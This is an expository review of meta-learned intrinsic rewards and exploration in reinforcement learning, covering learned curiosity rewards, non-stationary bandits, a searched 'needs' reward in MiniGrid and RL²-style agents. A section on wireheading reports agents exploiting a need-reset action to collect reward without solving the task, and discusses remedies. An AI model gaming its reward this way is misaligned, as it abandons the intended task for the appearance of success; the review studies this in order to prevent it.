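Empty Rooms is not among the worlds where the lifetime return helped. There, the agent usually explores and succeeds in the same episode. If it enters a new room, it may reach the goal within a few steps, and if it doesn't, the episode's return is 0, the same as if it had stayed where it was. A reward for visiting new places can therefore emerge from an objective that covers only one episode, provided that a failed attempt doesn't lower the return. When trying something new may lower the present episode's return, the outer objective has to include later episodes for a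 reward for trying it to emerge.

### What to do and how to do it

If a learned reward captures what to achieve rather than how to act, it should also be useful to agents that act or learn differently from those it was trained with. Zheng and colleagues tested this by giving learned rewards to such agents.

These tests all used Random ABC. In one, the agent's controls were reversed, so that left moved it right and up moved it down. In another, the agent gained four diagonal moves. In a third, new agents learned by Q-learning, although the reward network had trained only with policy-gradient learners. The learned reward was useful in all three cases. Zheng and colleagues attribute the first two results to the fact that the network rewards changes in the agent's position rather than the actions that cause them.

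They compared this with two ways of passing on a policy. MAML gives every new agent the same starting weights, which the outer loop has chosen so that a few updates adapt them to the task. RL² gives each agent a recurrent policy that adapts through its memory. With the original controls, agents with the learned reward did better than MAML and eventually about as well as RL², which was ahead from the first episode. With reversed controls, both RL² and MAML did poorly because their policies had the old controls built in. An agent with extra actions or a different learning algorithm cannot use either method.

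The test with reversed controls is easier for the learned reward than it may appear. A policy that starts from random weights has not yet learned which action means left, so reversing the controls changes nothing for it, and only the reward network could have failed. The same change invalidates what RL² learned throughout its training. An RL² agent trained on different controls in different lifetimes might have learned to check them first, but the comparison did not include one.

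The Q-learning result is more informative because it suggests that the reward network had learned something about the three objects as well as how to steer one kind of learner. This is consistent with the principle that the best reward depends on the learner, since a reward can help Q-learning agents without being the best one for them.

### How independent of the task the curiosity is

Zheng and colleagues conclude that "task-independent" forms of intrinsic motivation such as curiosity emerged when such motivation was effective for the distribution of tasks used to train the reward. Calling it task-independent is reasonable in one sense, because until the agent finds the goal in Empty Rooms, the learned reward favours unvisited cells wherever the goal may be, and so does not depend on which task the agent has drawn.

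The exploration that the learned reward produces depends on the distribution of training lifetimes. The network stops rewarding novelty after one success because every training lifetime had one goal, and it steers the agent away from B because B was never good. If a lifetime contained a second, better goal, or an unusually valuable B, the same reward would presumably keep the agent from finding it. A hand-written count bonus ignores these regularities, so it does worse in these worlds but would be safer if the regularities no longer held.

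The experiments did not test this. They varied the controls and learning algorithms but kept the same objects and reward ranges, and new lifetimes came from the training distribution. In Empty Rooms, the outer loop trained on the equivalent of at least 25,000 full lifetimes. The four small rooms have far fewer cells than that, so every goal position had almost certainly appeared many times during training.

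*Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* offers some evidence about less similar tasks. It also trains a recurrent reward network over many lifetimes, but uses ordinary reinforcement learning instead of a meta-gradient, treating the network as an agent whose actions are the rewards it gives. The learners control a simulated robot arm and have 4,000 steps, or eight episodes, to learn a task whose goal position they cannot see. On three skills (reaching a point, closing a door and pressing a button), the learned reward led to more successes than a detailed reward written by hand. It worked as well for 50 new goal positions as for the 50 used in training.

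In another test, the network trained on ten skills and was then used to teach policies five others, such as opening a drawer or pulling a lever. The policies improved from their random start but succeeded considerably less often than on the training skills. This suggests that what such a network learns depends on the kinds of task it has seen, although each method had only three training runs. Success rates also do not show whether the rewards favoured novelty.

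It is also unclear which part of the system is curious. The policy in Empty Rooms trains only on intrinsic reward, so for the policy a new room is rewarding in itself. But this is valuing novelty for its own sake only in the weaker sense, because the learned reward stops encouraging the agent to look into another room once it has found the goal, even though looking would take a few steps at most. The penalty on B is weaker evidence for this, since a visit to B earns 0.5 less on average than a visit to C.

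The reward network also drives much of the exploration, using its memory to track what the agent has tried, detect when the search is over and then redirect the policy. Zheng and colleagues note that one can regard the whole system as a special case of RL², with the policy's weights and the reward network's internal state together serving as the memory. On that view, the intrinsic reward is a signal between two parts of one adaptive agent. It looks like curiosity because the designers gave the history only to the part that sets rewards, not to the part that chooses actions.

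The foraging experiment had the same limitation, since its agent could use its record of past actions only through the reward. In Zheng and colleagues' work, the outer loop no longer needs a ready-made novelty feature. Given a general memory, tasks in which something valuable is hidden, and credit for later reward, it can construct a reward for exploring on its own. It had to use a reward because it could change nothing else. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, lets the outer loop learn a complete learning algorithm, in which a tendency to explore could take the form of an update rule and never appear as a reward.

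## Learning when the task changes within a lifetime

In Empty Rooms and Random ABC, rewards stay the same for a whole lifetime, so the learned reward can permanently stop encouraging exploration once the agent has found the best option. An agent that never explored again would lose reward if the best option later became the worst. Zheng and colleagues built an environment where this happens, Non-stationary ABC, which uses the same room as Random ABC. Object B is always worth −0.5. Of the other two objects, one is worth 1 and the other −1, and they swap values every 250 episodes, or three times in a 1,000-episode lifetime.

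### A penalty that comes before the swap

By the time of a swap, the agent has had hundreds of episodes to learn to go to the object worth 1, and a policy that almost always makes the same choice is slow to change. Suppose the policy made a single choice between A and C, choosing A with probability $p$. The average policy-gradient update would be proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ but only 0.0099 when $p = 0.99$. The policy with $p = 0.99$ therefore learns about 25 times more slowly, even though choosing A now reduces its reward by 1 in almost every episode.

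The learned reward prepares the agent for the swap at episode 500. It turned negative a few episodes beforehand, although the agent was still going to the right object. The policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, then rose. After the swap, the agent recovered faster than agents trained on the task reward or with a count bonus.

Going to the wrong object just before the swap lowers total reward by 2, and going to the right one just after it raises total reward by 2. Making the policy more random before the swap therefore increases total reward if it prevents more mistakes after the swap than it causes before. An outer loop that scored each episode separately would count only the early mistakes. The designers also added some randomness by setting the fixed bonus for a random policy five times higher here than in their other three worlds.

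Zheng and colleagues describe the changes as regularly repeated, and this limits what the result can show. The swaps came after the same episodes in every training lifetime, and the reward network received a marker at the end of each episode, so it could learn when to expect them. If each episode instead had a 1 in 250 chance of a swap, no moment would be better than another for preparing. The network could only keep the policy slightly random all the time or respond after the agent received an unexpected −1. (The boxes experiment had a similar limitation, because the food always appeared halfway through life.)

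The extra randomness also has little to do with curiosity. A and C always have opposite values, so one visit to either reveals both, and a network that has learned the schedule can predict their values after the swap. The policy needs to try C again because it has no memory apart from its weights and must relearn what to do. The negative reward helps it unlearn a habit but gives no bonus for reaching anything new or uncertain.

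### Responding to a fall in reward

An outer loop can also learn to increase exploration after a change. *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (Luketina, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a grid world from *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (2021). The grid has a red square and a blue square, one worth 1 and the other −1, and their values swap every 100,000 steps. The agent's only memory is its weights, so it has to relearn its policy after each swap.

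Here the outer loop ran during one long lifetime and adjusted only how strongly training favoured a random policy. When the meta-gradient tuned this strength as a single number, the strength stayed almost constant, and the agent collected 6% more reward than with the best fixed strength. In another version, a small network calculated the strength from the agent's recent rewards. It raised the strength sharply after each flip, and the agent collected 40% more reward than with the best fixed strength.

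The flips were as regular as the swaps in Non-stationary ABC, but this network could not have anticipated them because its input covered only the last ten batches of experience, or about 160 steps, far too few to count to 100,000. It had learned to explore when rewards fell, a rule that could also work when changes come at unpredictable times.

### Intrinsic motivation without an intrinsic reward

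Sandbrink, Christian and colleagues (2024), in *Can reinforcement learning model learning across development?*, trained agents for changes at random times. They used a ten-armed bandit, a task with no places to move between, in which the agent repeatedly chooses one of ten options, or arms. A lifetime is a single episode of 100 choices. The agent combines two learners:

- The extrinsic learner uses Q-learning and starts every lifetime with its estimates of all ten payouts at zero.
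- The intrinsic learner is a recurrent network with 64 memory units. Its weights carry over from one lifetime to the next. In the settings without changes, its only input is the agent's previous choice.

Each learner gives a probability for every arm, and the agent acts on the average of the two:

$$\pi_{\text{agent}} = 0.5\,\pi_{\text{extr}} + 0.5\,\pi_{\text{intr}}$$

The outer loop trains the network's weights over 500,000 lifetimes to maximise the expected lifetime return of the combined agent, the same objective that Zheng and colleagues used for their reward network. But Sandbrink and colleagues' network influences each choice directly rather than through a reward, and the extrinsic learner's estimates still describe real payouts. The researchers see this as a safety advantage because an intrinsic reward usually comes after an action, too late to prevent a dangerous one.

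Intrinsic motivation here means motivation that does not depend on the rewards an agent has received, although it may depend on what the agent has done. The network still gets some information about rewards indirectly, because about half of the choices it observes come from the extrinsic learner. An arm that is chosen often therefore probably gives high rewards.

### Exploration in three kinds of bandit

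Sandbrink and colleagues compared the trained agents with two standard methods. One picks a random arm half the time and otherwise picks the arm with the highest estimated reward. The other, upper confidence bound (UCB), adds a bonus for arms it has seldom tried. The table gives the average total reward over a lifetime.

| Setting | Learned motivation | Random half the time | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
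| Payouts fixed for each lifetime | 87.7 | 59.9 | 72.9 |
| First arm always best | 999.9 | 532.7 | 908.2 |
| 10% chance of new payouts at each step | 47.0 | 20.0 | 43.0 |
| 20% chance | 32.0 | 18.0 | 33.0 |
| 50% chance | 12.0 | 17.0 | 7.8 |

In the stationary setting, each lifetime began with new payouts drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The network at first spread its probability over all ten arms, then gradually concentrated it on one. UCB instead repeatedly moved the agent away from its preferred arm because the agent had tried that arm most often.

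The higher score in this setting is weaker evidence than it looks. The best of ten such arms is worth 1.54 on average, so an agent that chooses randomly half the time cannot average more than about 77, however well it learns. The reported statistics are also inconsistent. Sandbrink and colleagues give a standard error of 25.9 for the score of 87.7, but report $t$-values of about 17 for its leads of 27.8 and 14.8 over the other methods. With that standard error, the $t$-values would be about 1.1 and 0.6, and no single standard error could make them nearly equal.

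In the setting with a fixed reward structure, the first arm has an average payout of 10 in every lifetime, while the others still average 0. The network favoured the first arm from the first step, so there was no early exploration to decline with age. Sandbrink and colleagues compare this preference to instinctive fear or attraction. UCB scored about 92 points less than the network, roughly the reward lost by trying each of the other nine arms once. The same training produced early exploration in the stationary setting, but here a new agent has nothing useful to find out.

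In the volatile setting, the arms may get new payouts after each step. The chance of this, called the volatility, is constant within a lifetime but differs between lifetimes. The network now also receives the rewards so that it can detect changes. Giving it the rewards departs from the researchers' definition of intrinsic motivation, though they say a separate signal of change could replace the rewards as input.

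Sandbrink and colleagues report that the network explored more in lifetimes with higher volatility, though they plot this trend without quantifying it. Because the payouts change at random times, the network had to adjust to what happened within the lifetime and could not follow a schedule. Age also matters less here than in the stationary setting, because each change makes earlier discoveries useless and gives the agent a reason to search again.

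The scores do not show that this adjustment was especially effective. The significance tests treat the other methods' averages as exact, although these have standard errors of 4 to 5 points. Only the leads over the half-random agent at 10% and 20% volatility are clearly larger than these errors. At 50% volatility, which was outside the training ranges of 0 to a third and two thirds to 1, the half-random agent had the higher average.

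A very simple rule, staying with an arm after a positive payout and switching after a negative one, would have done better at 50% volatility. It would average about 26 if payouts were exact, and about 19 if each payout included random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The combined agent may do worse partly because the extrinsic learner makes half of its choices. That learner moves its estimates only a tenth of the way towards each new payout, so they lag when payouts change.

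### The comparison with human development

In a workshop version of the work, *Using adaptive intrinsic motivation in RL to model learning across development*, Sandbrink and colleagues suggest that the shift from exploration to habit could capture how people's tendency to explore changes as they grow up. They did not fit the model to human choices, so it matches people only in the general direction of the change.

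This is weak evidence about people, because many learners with finite lives and fixed payouts should explore first and then settle on an option. The learning rules that Jackson and colleagues trained also shifted from optimism to pessimism over an agent's lifetime, in quite different tasks. The bandit agents make only 100 choices in a lifetime, and their networks don't grow or gain abilities as a child's brain does.

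Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba also made a more specific comparison, between the evolved schedules and the order in which human motivations develop. The three bonuses stand for stages of that development: causing effects in early infancy, seeking novelty later in infancy, and being drawn strongly to rewards in adolescence. None of the evolved schedules followed this order. A hand-written schedule that did follow it scored zero on both tasks. But constant, equal weights also scored zero on both, so the bonuses may have been too large, whatever their order.

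Nussenbaum and Hartley (2024), in *Meta-learned models as tools to test theories of cognitive development*, propose a better use for such models. In many experiments, children make more exploratory or erratic choices than adults. They usually earn less as a result but learn more about how the task works. One explanation is that children's learning is tuned to environments that reward exploration, for instance because children have longer to use what they find out. Another is that children lack the cognitive capacity to carry out the more profitable strategy.

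The two explanations are hard to separate in children, but researchers can vary a network's training environment and its capacity independently. Nussenbaum and Hartley cite experiments by Binz and Schulz that varied both. Networks trained with more variable rewards explored in a more human-like way. Letting networks use more complex algorithms changed their exploration in ways that resembled how people's exploration changes during adolescence. Both explanations therefore have some support, and Nussenbaum and Hartley expect experience and capacity to interact.

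Sandbrink and colleagues varied the environment but not the network's size, so their results cannot separate the two explanations. There is some evidence that people learn on two timescales, though it does not concern exploration. In *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates*, Simoens, Braem and colleagues found that people adjust how strongly they react to new outcomes both quickly, within a block of trials, and slowly, as they learn what is typical of a particular location.

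### How speed and predictability affect exploration

An agent can prepare for predictable changes, as in Non-stationary ABC, but when changes come at random, as in the volatile bandits, it can only respond afterwards or stay ready all the time. Faster change does not always favor exploration. Sandbrink and colleagues found more exploration when payouts changed more often, but in the earlier example with an untried option, trying it became a losing choice once redraws were fast enough.

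The two results differ because volatility changes how much reward the agent gives up by exploring in the bandits, but not in the earlier example. In the earlier example, trying the unknown option means giving up a safe reward and probably taking a loss, however often the payoff changes. In the bandits, an untried arm has an expected reward of 0, so trying it means giving up the reward expected from the best known arm. If that arm just gave a reward of 1, its expected reward at the next step is 0.9 when volatility is 10%, but only 0.5 when volatility is 50%. The agent therefore gives up less by exploring as volatility rises, even though what it learns is useful for less time. At 100% volatility, every choice is equally good and nothing the agent learns is useful. More varied choice at high volatility therefore doesn't necessarily mean that information has become more valuable.

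The value of learning about an option also depends on whether its true value changes gradually or suddenly. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) analyses options whose true values drift by random steps and are hidden from the agent by noise. It compares each option with a guaranteed income and calculates how much the chance to learn about the option adds to its value. Faster drift never lowers this added value, and stronger noise never raises it. Under drift, a good option remains good on average, and larger steps increase the chance of finding a very good one. After a redraw, the option has a new value and the agent's discovery is no longer useful. Piray expects the same directions to hold for sudden changes but leaves the question open. In the example with the untried option, however, more frequent redraws lower the added value.

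An agent that confuses noise with change can do worse than one that never explores. In Piray's simulations with four options that differed mainly in noise, UCB lost 100.1 in total reward compared with always choosing the best option, while an agent that never explored lost 84.5. This also complicates Nussenbaum and Hartley's suggestion that more random rewards are a possible reason for children's exploration. Larger differences between the options' true values could favour exploration, but more noise around those values would not.

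There also seems to be a limit to how fast an agent can usefully adjust its exploration. In the grid with two coloured squares, Luketina and colleagues found that learned exploration settings helped most reliably when flips came every 50,000 to 500,000 steps and the network received detailed information about the agent's progress. When flips came every 25,000 steps, none of the learned settings beat a fixed one.

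Non-stationary ABC and the volatile bandits differ in how fast and how predictably the task changes, but also in the task itself and the type of learner, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of speed or predictability. Zheng and colleagues did not test random swaps or other intervals, and Sandbrink and colleagues did not test scheduled changes. Neither experiment varied the speed of change within a lifetime, which would be needed to find out whether the rate of change early in life affects later exploration. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, call for tests that control how often a task changes and how visible the changes are, for agents that adapt through memory alone. A simple first test of the learned reward would be to train it on Non-stationary ABC with swaps at random times and see whether it still makes the policy more random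 before a swap, or only after the agent receives its first −1.

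## A searched reward on a new task and with a shortcut

Random swaps would test a learned reward on something absent from its training. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, by Chase Metoyer, reports two tests of this kind for a reward found by search. In the first, agents used the reward to learn a task that the search had not included, and the reward helped. In the second, agents had an extra action that satisfied the reward without any progress on the task, and they learned less than agents with only the task reward.

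### A reward made of four needs

The agents live in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with rooms, doors and keys. They get a task reward of up to 1 for succeeding and 0 for failing. The searched reward comes on top of this and works somewhat like hunger. An agent has four needs, each a number between 0 and 1, and each of four events relieves one of them: seeing a view that is new in the current episode, picking up an object, dropping one, and toggling something, which usually means opening a door. Every need starts each episode at 0.5 and then changes by

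$$h_k \leftarrow \text{clip}(h_k + g_k - s_k e_k,\; 0,\; 1)$$

where $e_k$ is 1 if the event has just happened and 0 otherwise, $s_k$ is the relief it brings, and $g_k$ is the rate at which the need refills. The clip keeps the need between 0 and 1. The four needs combine into a drive, and the reward is the fall in the drive from one step to the next:

$$V(h) = \sum_k w_k h_k^2, \qquad r_t = V(h_t) - V(h_{t+1})$$

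The search sets three numbers for each event, a weight $w_k$, a relief and a refill rate, making 12 in all. A weight can be negative, in which case the agent loses reward when the event happens.

For pickups, the search eventually selected a weight of 0.632, a relief of 0.633 and no refill. When the agent first picks up the key, its need falls from 0.5 to 0, because the relief is larger than the need. The agent receives a reward of $0.632 \times (0.5^2 - 0^2) = 0.158$. If it drops the key and picks it up again, it gets no reward, because without a refill the need stays at 0 for the rest of the episode.

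### Two searches and a public plan

Metoyer ran two searches of 120 candidates each. One drew candidates at random, and the other used CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that gradually shifts and reshapes its random draws towards candidates that have scored well. Metoyer trained new PPO agents with each candidate as the added reward, using three runs on each of two tasks, for 1,440 runs across both searches. Metoyer then re-tested the best candidates in another 120 runs with fresh random seeds, bringing the total to 1,560, and kept one winner from each search.

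One of the two tasks was DoorKey, where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal square. The Farama Foundation, which maintains MiniGrid, describes DoorKey as difficult for classical algorithms because the reward is sparse. In the other task, UnlockPickup, the agent must unlock a door and pick up a box in another room. The held-out task, KeyCorridorS3R2, has two rows of small rooms and a ball behind a locked door. According to the Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor*, the key is in another room and the agent isn't told which one, so it has to explore.

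The main measure is the area under the learning curve, which is the agent's success rate averaged over its whole training. An agent that succeeded from the start would score close to 1. Like the lifetime return in the optimal reward problem, it covers the period when the agent is still learning.

Metoyer put the search plan in a public, timestamped record on 28 October 2026, before any search results existed. The plan fixed the number of candidates, the rule for choosing the winners and the comparisons to test afterwards, so Metoyer could not pick favourable comparisons after seeing the results.

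### Results on the held-out task

The final evaluation trained 20 new agents with each reward on each task. One comparison reward is given for views that the agent has rarely had in the current episode. Another, the satiation reward, comes from Metoyer's *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), which gave agents three needs, for new views, pickups and doors, and set their strengths by hand. On the held-out task, the satiation reward responds only to new views, picking up the key and opening the locked door.

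The table gives the mean area and, in brackets, how many of 20 agents solved the task. The earlier study counts a task as solved if the success rate averages at least 90% over the last tenth of training.

| Reward | KeyCorridorS3R2 (held out) | DoorKey | UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES winner | 0.457 (4) | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) |
| Random-search winner | 0.298 (0) | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) |
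| Episodic novelty | 0.064 (0) | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) |
| Task reward alone | 0.004 (0) | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) |
| Satiation reward | 0.768 (20) | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) |

On the held-out task, the CMA-ES winner beat the random-search winner, episodic novelty and the task reward alone, as predicted in the plan. These leads are all very unlikely to be due to chance. The solved counts are weaker evidence, since 4 out of 20 against 0 could plausibly be luck. Most agents with the CMA-ES winner evidently learned to succeed fairly often, but not reliably.

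The satiation reward did much better still, solving the held-out task in all 20 runs. Metoyer suggests that the CMA-ES winner's reward for toggling is used up on the first door the agent opens, which may not be the locked one. The satiation reward responds only to the locked door, and the agent's need to open that door keeps growing until it does so. No experiment separated the effects of these two differences. On UnlockPickup, where the satiation reward responded to any pickup and any door, it scored far below both searched rewards.

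CMA-ES did not clearly outperform random search on the training tasks. The random-search winner scored slightly higher on DoorKey, and its deficit on UnlockPickup was within the noise. Metoyer's explanation is that only four choices mattered much: positive weights on pickups and toggles, and no refill for either. About one random candidate in 16 would get all four right, so 120 draws were plenty. The CMA-ES winner did better on the held-out task, but a comparison of two rewards does not establish that CMA-ES is the better method. The random-search winner gives only about 0.01 for a first pickup, compared with 0.158 for the CMA-ES winner, which may have hurt it in a world where the agent must find a hidden key.

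Scores from three training runs were also unreliable. Every CMA-ES finalist scored higher than every random-search finalist in those runs, but the order reversed on fresh seeds. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba scored each reward schedule on a single seed, which may be why some of the chosen schedules later failed in most training runs.

### What the selected reward encodes

With the CMA-ES winner, an agent can earn the following amounts in an episode:

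| Event | Payment for the first time | Does the need refill? |
|---|---|---|
| New view | 0.139 | Yes, from empty to full in about 258 steps |
| Pickup | 0.158 | No |
| Drop | 0.242 | No |
| Toggle | 0.102 | No |

The total is 0.64, which is the most any episode can give, because the rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. The refilling need for new views does not raise this limit, because the agent loses reward while the need grows and the next new view only restores what was lost. After 50 steps without a new view, for example, the agent has lost about 0.02 and can recover only that amount. If every step brings a new view, the need stays at zero and adds no further reward. After the first new view, this part of the reward is therefore closer to a small penalty for seeing nothing new than to a bonus for novelty.

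The term for new views is the only curiosity-like part of the reward. Both searches gave it a positive weight and a need that refills, which suggests that it was useful, but Metoyer did not measure its contribution by removing it. The other three events probably contributed most of the reward's benefit. *Satisfied, Not Solving* tested the need for new views alone on DoorKey. That reward solved 11 of 20 runs with slow refill and none with faster refill. Episodic novelty solved 17, and the full satiation reward solved all 20. Episodic novelty alone also did badly on the held-out task.

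It is less clear why dropping an object earns the highest reward. An agent can carry only one thing, so it has to put down the key before it can pick up the box in UnlockPickup or the ball in the held-out task. DoorKey doesn't require dropping anything, but an agent that maximises its total reward should still drop the key once per episode, because that takes one step and earns 0.242. The search results also don't settle whether rewarding drops helps. Among the random-search candidates, those with a negative weight on drops scored higher on average.

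All the needs return to 0.5 at the start of each episode, so the agent is rewarded for its first pickup in the thousandth episode just as it was in the first, whether or not it has mastered the task. The recurrent reward network of Zheng and colleagues could stop encouraging exploration after a success because its memory covered the whole lifetime. Metoyer's searches could find only a reward that guides the agent within an episode. Metoyer also chose the four events, including one that requires a record of every view in the episode, so the searches determined only how much reward each event should give and how often.

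### How far the transfer goes

The search did not use the held-out task, but that task resembles the training tasks. All three involve fetching a key and opening a door, and a reward for first pickups and toggles suits that sequence. The claim of transfer is based on this one held-out task, and Metoyer recommends searching across tasks with more varied structures.

A second experiment had a similar result. In *Meta-learning Adaptive Intrinsic Reward Weighting for Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ziki (2025) took an existing curiosity bonus based on prediction error and trained a recurrent network to set only its weight at every step. The training used an evolutionary method to maximise the total task reward that agents collected over 5 million steps, either by unlocking a door or by crossing an empty room.

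On four sizes of DoorKey, which the network had not trained on, agents reached an average final return of 0.533. On UnlockPickUp they reached 0.284, about a hundred times the return of agents with a fixed weight that Ziki had tuned for that task. When the network could not observe the agent's actions, the averages fell to 0.012 and 0. Ziki thinks the actions indicate what kind of task the agent is in. One of the training tasks involved a key and a door, so this too is transfer to tasks made of familiar parts.

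### An action that resets the needs

Wireheading is when an agent manipulates its reward signal instead of doing what the reward is meant to encourage. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) traces the term to 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains compulsively stimulated themselves instead of seeking food. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with a reward function from tampering with its input. Metoyer's test involves tampering with the input.

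MiniGrid agents have a seventh action, called "done", that does nothing in these tasks. Metoyer changed it so that it set all four needs to zero, and trained new agents on DoorKey with the CMA-ES winner. With this reset, the mean area fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of agents that solved the task fell from 20 out of 20 to 4 out of 20.

The agents with the reset also scored lower than agents trained on the task reward alone, which scored 0.286. This comparison is less certain, because the seeds differed and the gap is only about two standard errors. The earlier study gives stronger evidence, since on identical seeds, agents trained on the task reward alone solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs, and agents trained on the satiation reward with a reset action solved it in one.

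Part of the explanation follows from the reward itself. If the agent resets its needs at the start of an episode, it receives the whole 0.64 at once. The needs for pickups, drops and toggles never refill, so for the rest of the episode the agent gets nothing extra for taking the key or opening the door, and the reward does not guide it towards the goal.

The task is still just as worth solving when agents can reset their needs. The shortest route to the goal on DoorKey is typically about 17 steps, so an agent that reset its needs once and then walked to the goal would collect about 0.64 from its needs and 0.97 from the task (before discounting). An agent that only reset its needs could collect at most 0.64. Agents with the reset collected 0.637 per episode from their needs, almost the maximum, but agents without it had collected 0.592 and also solved the task.

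The agents with the reset did not use it compulsively either. Late in training they used it on 7.9% of their steps, whereas an agent choosing at random among seven actions would use it on 14.3%. Their policies had stayed close to random. Metoyer offered an explanation in the earlier study but did not test it. An agent that acts nearly at random already resets its needs often enough to collect almost all the reward they can give, so it gains little by changing its behaviour. PPO also rescales its learning signal within each batch of experience, so frequent small rewards from resets may mask the rare reward for reaching the goal.

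### Why the search could not select against it

During the search, the seventh action had no effect. Two candidates that differed only in how much they would reward a reset would have scored the same on average, so the search had no basis for selecting the safer one.

Selection probably made the problem worse. Resetting at the start of an episode gives an agent a reward equal to a quarter of the sum of the four weights, so some possible rewards, those with a negative sum, would penalize it. But candidates with positive weights on pickups and toggles scored much better in the search. Those with a positive toggle weight, for example, averaged 0.351, against 0.075 for those with a negative one. These positive weights helped agents learn the tasks, but they also made resetting rewarding. Metoyer had preregistered the prediction that learning would collapse when the sum was positive.

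Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the search, so that a candidate that leads its agents to neglect the task would score lower. The search could still select only against the exploits it includes. It is not known whether any setting of these 12 numbers would both speed up learning and withstand a reset.

Penalizing each press of the reset is another remedy, and it worked for the satiation reward in the earlier study. A penalty of 0.1 per press restored success in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 restored it in only three. Metoyer has not tried a penalty with the searched reward, and has tested that reward with an unpenalized reset only on DoorKey.

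The theory of potential-based shaping suggests also adding a discount factor to the reward and adjusting it at the end of the episode. The reward is already a difference between two values of the drive, so it lacks only these two parts of the form that cannot mislead a planner. With both, a planner would gain nothing by resetting its needs. PPO might still fail to learn the task, as it did before, even though solving the task was already the best way to collect reward.

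## Exploration by agents with memory and no curiosity reward

An agent trained only on task reward has no added reward to collect by a shortcut. It can still learn to explore if it remembers earlier episodes and its training counts the reward from all of them. The standard method is RL², the recurrent policy that Zheng and colleagues compared with their learned reward. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained this policy with a policy-gradient method, as Zheng and colleagues did in their inner loop. But the RL² policy depends on everything that has happened in the lifetime so far, and the return $G_t$ counts the discounted task reward from step $t$ to the end of the lifetime, not just the episode.

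Suppose the agent is looking for a target in a maze and walks into a dead end in the first episode. The walk earns no reward, but if remembering it helps the agent reach the target sooner in the second episode, $G_t$ includes that gain. Training then makes similar walks more likely in new mazes.

Duan and colleagues tested this in mazes that the agent saw only through first-person images. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the target and lost 0.04 per step, and it had two episodes in each maze. In new 5 × 5 mazes, its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. In 9 × 9 mazes, a size it had not trained on, the average fell from 180.1 to 151.8. These figures come from the best of several training runs, and the agent from that run still sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again.

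The shorter second route means the agent used what it remembered. But the agent may not have searched the maze to prepare for the second episode, because finding the target earned it a reward in the first episode too.

### Paying for information

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, built a bandit in which an agent can get information by accepting a lower expected immediate reward. The bandit has eleven arms, and the agent gets five pulls per lifetime. One of the first ten arms gives a reward of 5, and the other nine give 1. The eleventh gives between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identifies the arm that gives 5 (0.2 means the second arm, for example).

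On the first pull, an ordinary arm gives an average reward of 1.4 and the eleventh arm gives 0.55. An agent that starts with the eleventh arm therefore earns 0.85 less on that pull, on average, but it can then collect 5 on each of the four remaining pulls, for an average total of 20.55. An agent that tries the ordinary arms one by one, and stays with the best arm if it finds it, averages a total of 11.

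The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and the best arm from then on. This is clear instrumental exploration, because the agent gave up reward for information and then used it. Wang and colleagues added a bonus for random choices during training, but they reduced it to zero by the end, and it did not favour the informative arm.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared recurrent networks of this kind with the exact Bayes-optimal player on two-armed bandits lasting 20 pulls. The networks collected almost the same reward. If each pull gives a reward of 0 or 1, the optimal player needs to remember only the number of successes and failures on each arm. Mikulik and colleagues checked whether they could translate the optimal player's records into the network's memory states and back. The translations worked fairly well, but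 they often worked about as well for untrained networks, so the match in reward is the stronger evidence.

### Crediting early episodes only for what comes later

Training on lifetime return does not always produce a thorough search. *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Stadie, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested RL² in Krazy World, a grid in which the colours and effects of the tiles change from task to task. Some tiles kill the agent, some open only with a key, and several may be goals, each worth a reward of 1. The RL² agents repeatedly found one goal and then stopped exploring, although there could be others.

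Their alternative, E-RL², leaves the reward from the first few episodes out of the return that training maximises:

$$G_t = \sum_{j \ge t} \gamma^{j}\,\chi_j\, r_j$$

Here $\chi_j$ is 0 in the exploratory episodes and 1 afterwards. The network still receives the rewards from those exploratory episodes as input, so it can learn where the goals are, but its actions in them get credit only for reward in later episodes.

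Suppose a lifetime has two episodes, and the agent already knows a goal worth 1. If it goes there in both episodes, it earns 2. If it spends the first episode checking unknown tiles, it earns nothing in that episode and 1.5 on average in the next. RL² counts reward from both episodes, so it favours the known goal (2 against 1.5), whereas E-RL² counts only the second episode, so it favours checking the unknown tiles (1.5 against 1). An agent that stops exploring may therefore be maximising its objective.

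E-RL² reached the highest final reward in Krazy World. In a second test, it solved many of the mazes, while RL² succeeded only sporadically. But the tests favoured E-RL², because Stadie and colleagues gave each agent three exploratory episodes and scored only the fourth and fifth, which E-RL² trains for. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that ignoring early rewards makes the training signal sparser, though it may help when pursuing immediate reward prevents useful exploration.

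Stadie and colleagues made a related change to MAML, the method that gives every new agent the same starting weights. They added a term that credits the starting policy for the reward the agent earns after it has learned from that policy's experience. The new version learned faster in Krazy World. They had expected the term to encourage exploration, but they left open whether that was why the new version learned faster.

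### Three proposed conditions

Rentschler and Roberts set out to identify what such exploration requires. They proposed three conditions:

- **Recurring structure.** The task repeats, so that what the agent learns early is still useful later.
- **Memory.** The agent can retain and use its experience from earlier episodes.
- **Long-horizon credit.** Training connects the gathering of information with the reward it brings in later episodes.

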